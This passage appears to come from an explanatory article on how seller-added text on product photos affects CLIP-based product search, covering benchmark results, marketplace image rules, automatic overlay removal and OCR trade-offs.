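| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 65.19% | 69.13% | 3.94 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.92% | 63.20% | 0.28 |
| Baichuan2-7B-Chat | 64.19% | 64.57% | 0.38 |

The system's average relative gain across all three language models is about 2.4%, and it barely improved with the two larger ones. The 6.04% average improvement reported in the paper's abstract is the relative gain with the first model only.

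With the first language model, most of the gain came from using the product text. Replacing the free queries with text-based ones raised Hit Rate@100 from 65.19% to 67.45%, and using both kinds raised it to 68.11%. Adding the gates raised it to 68.90%, and adding the additional loss function raised it to 69.13%.

Text-based queries could help with clean photos too, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from ignoring overlays. A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers added badges, banners and bars with words such as "SALE" and "Free Shipping" to Amazon photos of clothing, shoes and jewelry. The table shows Hit Rate@50.

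| Test photos | NoteLLM-2 | TGQ-Former |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 69.41% | 69.46% |
| One overlay on about 40% of photos | 68.93% | 69.27% |
| Up to five overlays on most photos, most backgrounds replaced | 67.55% | 68.33% |

TGQ-Former lost less accuracy, but the overlays had little effect on either system. Both systems had each product's title, brand and category as text, which probably reduced the overlays' effect.

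Cropping the photos instead barely helped. Guo and colleagues cropped each picture to a central square, with sides 90% or 80% as long as the picture's shorter side, to cut off banners near the edges. In the system without text-based queries, Hit Rate@100 rose from 65.19% to 65.26% with the 90% crop and 65.22% with the 80% crop. They suggest that useful context, such as packaging or matching accessories, often appears alongside the overlays. Cropping also can't remove text that runs across the product.

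None of these tests used typed queries. The added words were general sales phrases, so the tests don't show what happens when a seller prints "wedding dress" on a photo of a handbag. The approach would still fit a search index, because the guidance comes from the listing and the shop can compute the embedding in advance.

A dishonest seller could exploit that guidance by putting the false words in the title as well. An overlay that repeats the title can raise the CLIP similarity between photo and title, so the gate might count the false title and overlay as a match.

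### Marketplace rules on added text

Large shopping services already restrict text on product photos. The table compares Google's *Image link [image_link]*, which covers listings in Google Merchant Center, with Amazon's *Image issues*, eBay's *Picture policy* and Walmart's *Product detail page*. The purpose given for Amazon's restriction comes from *Listings Lounge*, a forum post by Manny_Amazon, a staff member.

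| Service | What the rule bans | Stated purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Added text, offers, watermarks and logos on the main photo | A clear view of the product, without text that distracts shoppers |
| Amazon | Text, logos, graphics and watermarks on the main photo | Quality and accuracy, so that customers can evaluate items |
| eBay | Added text, artwork, marketing and watermarks | A better buying experience, more sales and visibility in search engines |
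| Walmart (outside sellers) | Watermarks and seller names or logos on the main photo; promotional language on any photo | Accurate content and a positive shopping experience |

None of these pages mentions CLIP or the effect of lettering on embeddings. In September 2017, years before OpenAI released CLIP, eBay announced that listings with watermarked photos would disappear from its search results the following March. It had dropped the plan by December, according to its *Update regarding our Picture Policy enforcement* (2017), but still advised sellers to remove watermarks because they can deter buyers and lead Google and Facebook to reject the listings.

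Rules like these could limit the shortcut by keeping false labels off product photos, but they leave gaps. Amazon's ban on text covers the main photo, and *Product Image Requirements and Best Practices*, by TaylorR_Amazon, suggests that sellers consider infographics for the others. A search system that embeds every photo in a listing would also process the text in those infographics.

Walmart has a looser rule for its suppliers. Its *Product Content Policy* allows overlays and text, such as the number of items in a multipack, on the main photo if the product remains clearly visible. It warns that Google's shopping pages may reject such pictures.

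### Removing overlays automatically

Google's *Allow Merchant Center to improve your product images* describes an automatic tool meant to get sellers' rule-breaking photos approved for display on Google. The tool is off by default. When a seller turns it on, it tries to remove "any text, watermarks, overlays, or logos detected in the image" and replaces the photo if it succeeds. It keeps the original if the change would lower the picture's quality, as may happen with complex collages, dense watermarks or heavy text over the product. Sellers can download a list of the products whose photos it changed.

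eBay has worked on a similar process for the copies it sends elsewhere. Morton (2025), in *Are Your eBay Images Being Altered By AI Without Your Knowledge?*, quotes an eBay advertising manager who described efforts to keep the watermarked photo on eBay and send Google a version without the watermark. eBay's chief executive also said that the company uses AI to change pictures for advertising on other sites. Morton found a listing whose photo had added text on eBay but not on Google Shopping, although she couldn't tell whether AI had made the change.

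A search provider could show shoppers the seller's photo but compute the embedding from a copy with the text removed. Jenq and Shen did the reverse and embedded copies with titles printed on them. With a cleaned copy, the words "wedding dress" on a handbag could no longer match the query through the picture. The provider would have to compute new embeddings from the cleaned copies but could keep the same encoder.

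### Labels that belong to the product

A text detector finds both lettering the manufacturer printed on the product and lettering the seller added to the photo. Google allows names and logos that are physically part of the product, so a tool that follows this rule has to distinguish a label on a bottle from a slogan placed over the photo. Google's description of its automatic tool doesn't explain how it does this.

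Amazon sellers have complained about mistakes of this kind. A seller replying to Manny_Amazon blamed an automated system for repeatedly suppressing photos of gift baskets because the products inside had writing on their packaging. In another forum thread, *Product suppressed in error*, a seller reported frequent trouble with greeting cards that say "Happy Birthday". A third seller, in *MAIN Image suppressed*, couldn't photograph a product without its logo because the logo was permanently attached. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how often the system is wrong.

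An automatic tool that erased such lettering could remove the best evidence for a search. Without its label, the bottle of "Lumo" soap would score about the same as any other soap bottle in a search for the brand. The text on packaging often identifies a flavor, size or version, such as decaffeinated coffee, and may be the only visible difference between two products. For books, greeting cards and T-shirts with slogans, the lettering is part of what the customer buys. Erasing text can also damage the rest of the picture, as Lin and colleagues' control test showed.

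A provider can keep some of the information in the lettering by running OCR on the original photo before cleaning it. Text search can then use those words, while picture search uses the cleaned copy. Product titles and brand fields can fill some of the gaps when OCR misses a label. But the OCR index would also contain any false words the seller had printed on the photo, so a search for "wedding dress" could still return the handbag if the system gave text matches too much weight.
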